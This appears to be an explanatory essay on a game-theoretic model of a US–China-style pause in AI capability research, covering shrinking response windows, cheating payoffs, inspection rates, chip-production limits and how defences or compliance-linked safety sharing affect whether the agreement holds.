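Suppose two countries agree to pause capability research and continue safety research. Each worries that the other will secretly resume. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time a country has to notice cheating and respond. For the leader, it lasts until a cheating follower would reach the capability level at which the leader paused. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. The leader's window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's capability has changed.

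Gan gives each country four payoffs, using invented values:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond
- 2.5 if both comply
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats

Inspectors discover cheating at some monthly rate, after which the other country restarts development and both end up racing. To make cheating unattractive, that rate must be at least:

ln[(3.2 - 1.0) / (2.5 - 1.0)] / window = 0.383 / window

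Gan's assumed inspection costs also mean that neither country will accept a rate above 0.056 a month, because a higher rate would use up everything it gains by complying. The two limits meet at a window of 6.9 months. The follower's window falls to that length after 18.9 months, and the countries can't sustain the agreement from then on.

Halving the cost of inspection keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme, cooperation is possible until month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the original inspection cost. These dates depend heavily on invented payoffs, but the shrinking of the window does not, because it results from computing power growing while capability stands still.

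Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum inspection rate, a country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of going undetected until it is too late. To lower that chance, governments would need more inspection, and the agreement would end sooner.

The clock is a serious problem for long pauses. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, includes a five-year pause with AI held at the level of top human experts. The pause would need cheaper inspection, faster responses or limits on the growth of computing power to last that long.

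Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal of the last kind. More than two dozen researchers want manufacturers to stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. They propose a pause of about ten years. If it worked, a secret programme would have little new computing power, so the response window would stop shrinking. Countries would still have to account for the training chips that already exist.

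Defences can make such an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's payoffs, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries comply, 20 percent if one cheats and 40 percent if both race. If, for illustration, each country had defences that halved all three, racing would be less frightening and successful cheating more attractive, so the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 17.8 months. The window is only 12 months at the start, so the countries could not sustain an agreement unless inspection became about a third cheaper.

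The result reverses if the extra protection comes only with compliance. Gan considers a term under which the follower matches the leader's safety research for as long as the agreement holds. He estimates that over a 36-month pause this cuts the risk under compliance by 32 percent, and cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. If the term instead halved the risk from 10 to 5 percent, cooperation would last until month 29.2. Countries could also make access to shared monitoring tools or joint testing conditional on compliance. They would lose some protection if the agreement failed, because they would lack these tools during the race, when they most needed them.
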